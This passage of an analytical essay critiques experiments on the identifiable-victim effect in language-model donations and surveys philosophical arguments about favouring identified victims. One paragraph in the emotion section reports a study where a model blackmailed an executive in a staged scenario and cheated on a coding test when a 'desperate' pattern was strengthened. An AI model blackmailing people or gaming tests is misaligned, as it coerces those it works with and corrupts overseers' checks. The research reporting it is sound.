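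Even a clear difference within a pair would not show that human approval caused it. Instruction tuning also teaches a model to follow a required format and play an assigned role, and Raiyan acknowledges that the two versions can differ in their training data and objectives. The hypothesis also fits the other models poorly. Fourteen of the 16 had further training, yet their gaps range from $1.60 in favour of identified victims to 68 cents in favour of statistical ones. Because Raiyan attributes both extremes to alignment training, the explanation predicts very little.

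Research on other biases has better comparisons, but their results are mixed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) tested seven kinds of cue that can sway a model's answer, such as a suggestion from the user. In four of five base models, cues changed the answer 0.2% to 4% as often as in the versions given further training. The base models already had a weak form of the internal pattern behind this behaviour, and further training made it three to five times stronger. Cheung and colleagues likewise found two moral biases in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1 but not in its base model.

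*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) concludes that models' cognitive biases originate in pretraining and that finetuning modifies them. It uses a stronger design called cross-tuning, in which two base models are each trained on the instruction data originally used for the other. The study measured 32 biases and tested whether models were more alike when they shared a base model or when they shared instruction data.

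Cross-tuning would work for the donation experiment too. If the gap depended on the instruction data rather than the base model, the later training would be responsible. To isolate the effect of training on human ratings, researchers would also need copies of one model saved just before and just after that training. They would have to choose the base models carefully, because pretraining data can already include the output of instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5's developers, for example, used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

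### Imitation of a study participant

The participant persona in Experiments 2 to 10 required the model to answer "as a person would". These experiments also used Rokia's letter or close variants of it. Researchers have quoted the letter for almost twenty years, so the models' training data very probably included it, along with the finding that people gave her more. A model could give more to Rokia only because participants do so in accounts of such experiments.

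However, the models did not reproduce the original results. Their gap was much smaller than people's, and the lesson about the effect halved people's gifts to Rokia but did not change the models'. The effect also did not depend on her name. LLaMA 3 70B Instruct gave an average of exactly $5.00 to identified victims, so Moussa and the other substitutes must have received as much as Rokia. If the models are copying anything, it is probably something vaguer, such as the idea that stories raise more money than statistics.

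Experiment 1 could test the persona's effect directly, since it included prompts without one, but Raiyan doesn't report those results separately. Based on the totals, the half of the answers that seems to be missing from the main result must average about $3 for each kind of victim. That is close to what identified victims received in Experiments 2, 4 and 6, which all used the participant persona. If the missing half also used it, the persona lowered gifts by about a dollar and did not widen the gap, which would be evidence against imitation. Analyzing the public data should settle this.

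The best argument for imitation is that the models' results match what people have written about the identifiable-victim effect better than how people behave. Large recent experiments find little or no effect in people, so a model that had learned from their behaviour should show almost none. But in all seven of Raiyan's direct comparisons, the models on average favour identified victims. A model that had learned from writing about the effect should show it clearly, because for years most accounts presented it as established.

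This argument is weaker than it looks, because models often show effects that people don't. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, gave three models the materials of 156 experiments from psychology and management journals. They prompted each model to imagine being a person invited to take part in an experiment. Where the original study found no significant main effect, GPT-4 produced one in 67.8% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 79.5% and DeepSeek V3 in 82.8%. The models can't have copied these effects from the published studies, which didn't report them.

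Cui and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had seen the studies. GPT-4 reproduced 75.0% of significant effects from studies published before 2022 and 68.2% from later ones. It reproduced 73.5% from freely available articles and 65.1% from paywalled ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did no better on heavily cited papers. Simple memorisation therefore explains little of the general pattern, though few of those studies are probably as widely retold as the Rokia study.

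Their results suggest another explanation for the puzzle, which is that models may respond to nearly any contrast between two texts, including contrasts that people ignore. The differences between conditions were two and a half to almost four times as large in the models as in people, and the models' answers varied only about half as much. Raiyan's models fit this pattern only partly, since their 27-cent gap was about a sixth of the gap in the first Rokia experiment.

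Familiar wording could affect a model's answers even if the model recalls no particular study. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier research and changed a few words in each to greatly alter its meaning. In one, cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him". On a scale from −4 to 4, the average human rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across all 30 scenarios, ratings of the original and altered versions correlated at .54 in people and .99 in GPT-4o-mini.

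Schröder and colleagues argue that a model's training gives us good reason to expect humanlike answers only when the prompt resembles the training text. Their evidence is strongest for the two GPT models, which are small or old by current standards. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correlation was .80, which did not differ significantly from the human figure after correction for multiple tests.

The same method could test Rokia's letter. One version would keep almost every word but say that Rokia *was* desperately poor and no longer needs help. Another would keep all the facts but express them in new words. A model that responds to the familiar wording would still give generously after the first version and less after the second, while a model that responds to Rokia's situation would give less after the first and still give generously after the second. Both versions should be tested with and without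 the participant persona.

### Something that works like emotion

Kogut and Ritov found that a single identified child caused people more distress, and they thought this distress explained the larger gifts. Raiyan looked for the same pattern in Experiment 8 with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through another variable and the part that doesn't. If identification raises the distress rating by *a*, and the gift rises by *b* with each extra point of distress when identification stays the same, then the part that passes through distress is *a* times *b*.

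| Path from identification to the gift | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Through distress ratings | 0.111 | 27% |
| Through empathy ratings | 0.024 | 6% |
| Through neither | 0.28 | 67% |

About a third of the total effect of 0.41 thus passed through the ratings, mostly those for distress. (Raiyan doesn't state the unit. If it is dollars, the total lies between the increases of 26 and 46 cents that life stories produced for one child and for eight.)

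This can't show that distress caused the gifts, because the models wrote the donation first and the ratings afterwards in the same reply. Suppose that distress has no influence at all. A model writes down a gift and then adds a distress rating to match, with some random variation. Identified victims receive larger gifts and therefore higher ratings, and the analysis still finds a path through distress. The share of the effect that seems to pass through the rating is then

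share = *r*²

where *r* is the correlation between gifts and ratings among victims presented in the same way. A correlation of .57 is enough to produce the 33%. In Experiment 1, gifts and ratings correlated at .35 for identified victims and .59 for statistical ones, which would produce shares of 12% and 34%. The published result is therefore about what one could expect if the ratings merely followed the gifts. Differences between models could have a similar effect, since a model that gives a lot may also choose high ratings.

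The details don't fit the human account well either. Raiyan found that the path through distress was stronger for one child than for eight, and treated this as agreement with Kogut and Ritov. But life stories raised the models' gifts to eight children more than their gifts to one. If distress were the main cause, gifts to the single child should have risen more.

Models' descriptions of themselves are also a poor guide to what they choose. Andric (*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, 2025) had 24 models rate their own altruism on 15 items and then make 17 forced choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. The self-ratings averaged 77.5% of the maximum, and the models chose the altruistic option in 65.6% of the choices. Those percentages are not really comparable, because a high score on a rating scale isn't a prediction about 17 particular dilemmas.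 The correlation is more informative, and it shows that models that rated themselves as more altruistic did not reliably choose more altruistically (r = .36, p = .08), though with only 24 models Andric could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

A better test of whether an emotion-like state affects a choice is to change the state inside the model and see whether the choice changes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). For each of 171 emotion words, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character with that emotion. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. This gave them a pattern of activity for each emotion, which they could strengthen or weaken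 while the model worked on something else.

The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities, from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses, by 212 points on average. Strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model had chosen half the time would win about 77% of its comparisons with the "blissful" pattern strengthened and about 15% with the "hostile" one strengthened.

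The patterns affected actions as well as stated preferences. In a staged scenario, an earlier version of the model blackmailed an executive in 22% of runs, and strengthening its "desperate" pattern raised this to 72%. Strengthening the same pattern also made the model cheat more often in a coding test, although its text showed no clear sign of desperation. An emotion-like state can therefore affect a model's decisions without showing in its text, which is another reason not to rely on Raiyan's written ratings.

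These findings make an emotion-like cause of the identifiable-victim effect plausible, but Sofroniew and colleagues did not test donations or identified victims, or claim that the model feels anything. Raiyan's 16 models did not include Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the only Claude model among them, Claude Opus 4.6, did not favour identified victims. Statistics might also change the patterns. The "terrified" pattern became stronger when a user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of the painkiller Tylenol instead of 1,000, so a number alone can activate it if the number implies danger.

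Their results also suggest that the emotion patterns come largely from pretraining. The base model's preferences were similar to the final model's, except on harmful tasks. Later training made patterns such as "gloomy" and "brooding" more active and patterns such as "playful" and "enthusiastic" less active. If emotion-like patterns do produce the identifiable-victim effect, training on human approval may have adjusted the effect without creating it.

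LLaMA 3 70B Instruct would suit a direct test because its weights are public and it shows the effect most clearly. Researchers could measure whether the letter about Rokia activates patterns linked to words such as "distressed" and "compassionate" more than the famine letter does, then weaken those patterns while the model processes each letter. If the patterns cause the gap, gifts to Rokia should fall more than gifts to the famine victims. Weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount would show whether any disturbance narrows the gap. The model would also need more than $5 to divide, since it already gives Rokia the maximum.

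### An inference about what the gift achieves

The last explanation is that a model trying to do the most good might reasonably prefer Rokia, because her letter describes a greater benefit from a gift than the famine letter does. This requires neither emotion nor imitation. It also fits the large gaps in Experiment 10, where the statistical texts described no treatment that a gift could pay for.

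This explanation fits Experiment 8 less well. Neither the text about the unnamed child nor the life story says what a dollar would buy, yet the story raised gifts by 26 cents. Also, if models favoured Rokia because her gift seemed to do more good, telling them to consider lives saved per dollar should have widened the gap, but the gap closed. The general reasoning instruction, which also mentioned the donation's impact, did appear to widen it.

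Raiyan did not directly measure what the models expected a gift to achieve. The closest measure is a rating of how appropriate it is to give money to the cause, which is not reported separately. A model might mention impact in the explanation at the end of its reply, but it writes that explanation after the donation, so the explanation has the same weakness as the distress ratings.

Researchers could instead ask about impact in a separate conversation. The model would read one letter and estimate how much good five dollars would do, without being asked to donate. If inference explains the gap, the models that expect much more good from a gift to Rokia should also favour her most. With only 16 models, the estimate of this correlation would be imprecise.

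A stronger test would move the promise from Rokia's letter to the famine letter. The famine letter would say that each gift will provide food, schooling and medical care for a child, while Rokia's letter would still give her name and describe her poverty. If the models were responding to the good a gift would do, they should give more to the famine victims. If they still gave more to Rokia, there would have to be another explanation, which the tests with altered wording and weakened emotion patterns could help to find.

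## Whether favouring the identified person is a mistake

Raiyan counts the identifiable-victim effect among the "affective irrationalities" that models learn from human writing, and tells the models in one Experiment 3 prompt that people favour identifiable victims "irrationally". *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find news passages that bias readers, also lists the effect as a bias. Some moral philosophers disagree. Whether they are right depends on who goes without help when the identified person receives it. That could be an unnamed person in the same danger, many people who each face a small risk, or many people who are already suffering.

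### The case for calling it a mistake

The main argument that it is a mistake is that equal needs deserve equal weight. A name doesn't make a child hungrier or make a dollar buy more food. Żuradzki (2018), in *The normative significance of identifiability*, quotes the bioethicists Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler, who wrote that "statistical lives saved are just as real as identified lives saved". They were arguing that preventing AIDS in Africa could save more people than treating it for the same money. Żuradzki largely agrees, arguing that knowing someone's surname or identity number, or that a charity has already picked them, gives a public official no reason to help that person first.

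Sympathy is not a good enough reason to favour the identified person either. Verweij (2015), in *How (Not) to Argue for the Rule of Rescue*, points out that people sympathise more easily with a good-looking mother of two than with an unemployed single patient who has few friends, though neither has a better claim to treatment.

"Irrational" is a poor word for favouring the identified person. A donor who always values one named child as much as one and a half unnamed children is consistent, and may be getting exactly what they want. "Unfair" is a better word, and the unfairness is more serious when an agency spends public money than when a person donates five dollars of their own. Raiyan's experiments mostly gave models the role of the individual donor, but Raiyan's warnings are about systems that allocate aid.

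### A named child and an unnamed child

The charge of unfairness is strongest when two people are in the same danger and only one has a name. The philosophical defences don't apply here, because "identified" has a wider meaning in them than in psychology. Daniels (2012), in *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, gives the example of Terry Q., who lies injured in a wrecked car on a particular street corner. Rescuers don't need to know Terry's name, because very minimal identification is enough.

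By that standard, the unnamed child in Raiyan's Experiment 8, a patient at a medical center, is already identified, so any argument for rescuing a particular person in danger applies as much to this child as to the one with a life story.

A name alone did not raise the models' gifts. Rokia's life story did, but it included her dangerously low weight, which a donor could defend as a reason to give more, as well as details that would not justify a larger gift, such as her braids.

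### One trapped miner and a hundred small risks

The best defence of favouring an identified person comes from contractualism, the view that an action is right if one could justify it to every person it affects. In T. M. Scanlon's version, we compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up, so saving one person from death comes before sparing any number of people a mild headache.

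Frick's *Contractualism and social risk* (2015) extends this view to risk. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) examines one of Frick's examples. A miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other workers, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. The safety work would save two lives on average. But Frick compares each person's claim before anyone knows the outcome. Jones faces certain death, while the safety work would reduce each other worker's risk by only two percentage points. Jones therefore has the strongest claim, so Frick's view favours the rescue.

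Frick accepts that this reasoning can go too far. With 1,000 other workers, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and Frick thinks that at some number the greater loss of life should outweigh Jones's claim. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, is more sceptical of such theories. Fried argues that many contractualist principles add up harms without being described that way, and that the rest would forbid almost everything people do, because nearly all ordinary conduct puts someone at some risk.

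Rüger's objection matters more for language models. Frick's argument favours Jones because he has a stronger claim than anyone else, and being identified does not strengthen his claim. If two people have equally strong claims and only one is named, the argument gives no reason to prefer the named person.

### What each worker would have wanted

Hare (2016) argues in *Should We Wish Well to All?* that we should do what is best in expectation for everyone. His reasoning is that we may act in one person's expected interest, and that dealing with a group can amount to dealing with many individuals in this way. Frick makes a similar argument with an example in which a million children will die of a virus unless they get one of two vaccines. The safe vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance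 of death.

Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to her, so it is the better choice for Ann. It is also the better choice for every other child, even though about 1,000 of them will die.

In the mine case, this argument supports safety work if the workers decide early enough. Suppose 101 workers know that one of them will be trapped, but not which one. A promise to rescue that person raises each worker's chance of survival by about one percentage point (1/101). The safety work raises it by about two, so every worker should prefer the safety work.

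But once Jones is underground, the safety work is no longer in his interest, and the principle of doing what is best for everybody doesn't settle what to do. The economist John Harsanyi would have officials decide as if they did not know who was who, even when they do. Hare doesn't go that far, and Żuradzki quotes Hare as writing that it matters "whether you know who is who". Hare's argument supports adopting a policy of prevention in advance, but it doesn't show that abandoning Jones would be right.

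This makes a person's claim depend heavily on when they are identified. Verweij considers a health service that sets its budget by comparing claims in this way. Patients who are already ill have a strong claim to expensive treatment. Those who fall ill the following week faced only a small risk of illness when the service set its budget, so they may get nothing. Verweij calls this highly arbitrary, if not unfair.

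Rüger makes a similar objection with a hypothetical case. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the rest. You must choose whether he shoots at the weak box, which would kill the person inside, or at the other 25, which would permanently disfigure the people inside but not kill them. Rüger rates life with the disfigurement at 9.5 out of 10.

If you can see that a hostage called Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires you to save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and each hostage's expected well-being is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's theory then requires you to let the person in the weak box die. Rüger sees no reason why being able to look inside should matter, and this seems right, since the person in the weak box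 loses just as much either way.

Favouring people in immediate danger is still not an obvious mistake. Frick's *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS* disputes Brock and Wikler's claim that equal worth rules out any priority for identified lives. Macklin and Cowan, in *Given Financial Constraints, It Would Be Unethical To Divert Antiretroviral Drugs*, also oppose moving scarce AIDS drugs from treatment to prevention. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, describes a conflict between two plausible principles, saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. John concludes that Frick's kind of contractualism identifies important considerations but may not fit all our moral intuitions.

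None of Raiyan's experiments tests this choice, though the lesson in Experiment 2 describes one like it. The lesson contrasts Baby Jessica, trapped in a well, with the thousands of children who will die in car accidents in the coming year. Many of the arguments for rescuing Jones also apply to her. After the lesson, however, the models had to respond to a hungry child or a famine, which is a different choice.

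### One hungry child and millions

The people in the famine letter are statistical victims only in that the letter presents them as numbers. Żuradzki reserves the term "statistical victim" for cases in which there is no fact about which person an action helps. After a mass vaccination, for example, there may be no fact about who would otherwise have died. Hare's *Obligations to Merely Statistical People* (2012) defends favouring an identified person in such cases because doing so greatly benefits one person, whereas the alternative only improves several people's chances. But the hungry people in Ethiopia are particular people who need food now, even if the donor will never learn their names.

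Their claims are at least as strong as Rokia's, since her letter says only that she faces a threat of severe hunger. When individual claims are equally strong, Scanlon's contractualism allows the choice to depend on how many people can be saved. It would favour saving eight children over saving Rokia if all were in equal danger and the same money could save either her or them. A minority of philosophers would toss a coin, which doesn't favour Rokia either.

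But five dollars can't save millions of people. It might feed one child through Rokia's programme or one unknown child through the general fund. Żuradzki discusses a similar choice, in which five men will die unless you act. You can save Anthony for certain, or save one of the other four without knowing which.

Defences of favouring identified victims disagree about this case. Frick's rule favours Anthony, because he has a claim to certain rescue and each of the others has only a 25% chance. Daniels holds that it matters morally when risk is concentrated on one person. Risk would be concentrated on Anthony if he were sure to die and the others were probably safe, but here all five will die without help. Żuradzki argues that if chances of survival are a good to share fairly, as Daniels's view seems to imply, it is fairer to give each of the four other men a chance than to give Anthony certain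 rescue.

Frick's rule also has the awkward consequence that a charity could strengthen a child's claim to a donation by assigning the child to a donor, without feeding anyone extra. In a fund for millions, each person's chance of benefiting from a particular five dollars is close to zero, so a child already chosen to receive the money would have a much stronger claim. Frick treats the strongest claim as only one consideration among several, and in this case that consideration seems weak.

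Raiyan's experiments match the three choices as follows:

| Experiment | What the models compared | Closest moral choice |
|---|---|---|
| 9, and the single-child texts in 8 | A sick child with more or fewer personal details | A named or an unnamed person in the same danger |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 | A hungry child or a famine, read separately | One victim or many existing victims |
| 4 | A hungry child or a famine, also side by side | One victim or many existing victims |
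| 7, and the comparison of one child with eight in 8 | Different numbers of hungry or sick people | One victim or many existing victims |
| 10 | A sick girl or figures for a whole region | One victim or many, some ill and others only at risk |
| None | | One certain victim or many small risks |

The models had to choose between recipients only in Experiment 4, and they were not told what a dollar would achieve for either. Their preference for Rokia may reflect unfairness, a reasonable guess about impact or something like Frick's rule. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, so it does not show that the preference is irrational.

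### Rescue as a public practice

Another defence appeals to solidarity, which Verweij describes as people standing together in a disaster. In 2010, 33 miners were trapped underground in Chile for 69 days, and rescuing them all cost $10 million to $20 million. Verweij asks whether it would have been better to spend that much on preventing future accidents, particularly if only three miners had been trapped. Abandoning them might save more lives, but it would deny the importance of solidarity, which Verweij thinks is valuable in itself as well as for the social cohesion it brings.

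Verweij acknowledges that the argument works best when a whole community feels threatened, as a mining town does when its miners are trapped. Patients with a rare disease may not inspire the same solidarity, and a popular patient or one from an influential family may inspire more than others. Verweij therefore rejects solidarity as a basis for dividing scarce money within a health service.

The Chilean rescue is an even weaker basis for favouring the identified person when a model ranks applications from strangers. The rescue's value came partly from people sharing a burden and refusing to abandon their neighbours. That might give a charity good reason to maintain an emergency rescue fund, but it doesn't justify giving more to the applicant with the most moving story.

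### Ranking requests for aid

A personal story can contain facts that should affect a ranking. In Experiment 10, Emily's weight is evidence of how ill she is, and her family's inability to pay suggests that she may go untreated without a donation. Her freckles and her dog, Biscuit, are irrelevant to both. Some details are harder to classify. Rokia used to help her mother carry water, which might just make her more likeable, or might mean that the family depends on her work.

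One way to decide whether a detail about a person is relevant is to imagine it as a plain entry on a form that every applicant has filled in. If it would still change the ranking, it is probably relevant. A child's weight would pass this test, but a favourite game would not.

A well-written application may be more moving, and it may also include relevant facts that a less experienced writer would leave out. Rewriting every application in plain language removes only the first advantage. If one application gives a child's weight and another doesn't, the model should ask for the missing figure, or send the application to someone who can, rather than assume that the second child is healthier. Hiding names, as a practical version of Harsanyi's proposal, could also help, as long as the model still sees the applicant's age and medical condition.

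The models in Experiment 4 favoured Rokia even when they had the famine figures as well as her story. *BAIT* does not count a personal story as biased when statistical context accompanies it, which is a sensible rule for judging a news article, but adding that context is not enough to stop a model from favouring the person in the story. An organisation could test its own system by submitting the same facts twice, once as a plain list and once as a vivid story, and checking whether the ranking changes.

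Even when all the facts are known, someone has to decide how much priority to give a person in immediate danger over a larger number of people at lower risk. Daniels thinks reasonable people can disagree about this. *Two Dreams* (2012), an editorial in the same issue of the journal, points to a further dispute about how to make public policy when neither side's arguments are decisive.

Neither a model nor whoever happens to write its prompt should settle that question by default. Someone who tells a model to maximise lives saved per dollar has already taken a side, and in *FairFund-Bench* changing the criterion named in the prompt greatly changed how models divided money. The organisation responsible for the money should consult people who may need its help, then set and publish its priorities before it sees the applications. Those priorities should also cover people whose need arises later.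 The model can then apply them and report when a small change in them would reverse a ranking, so that a person can decide.
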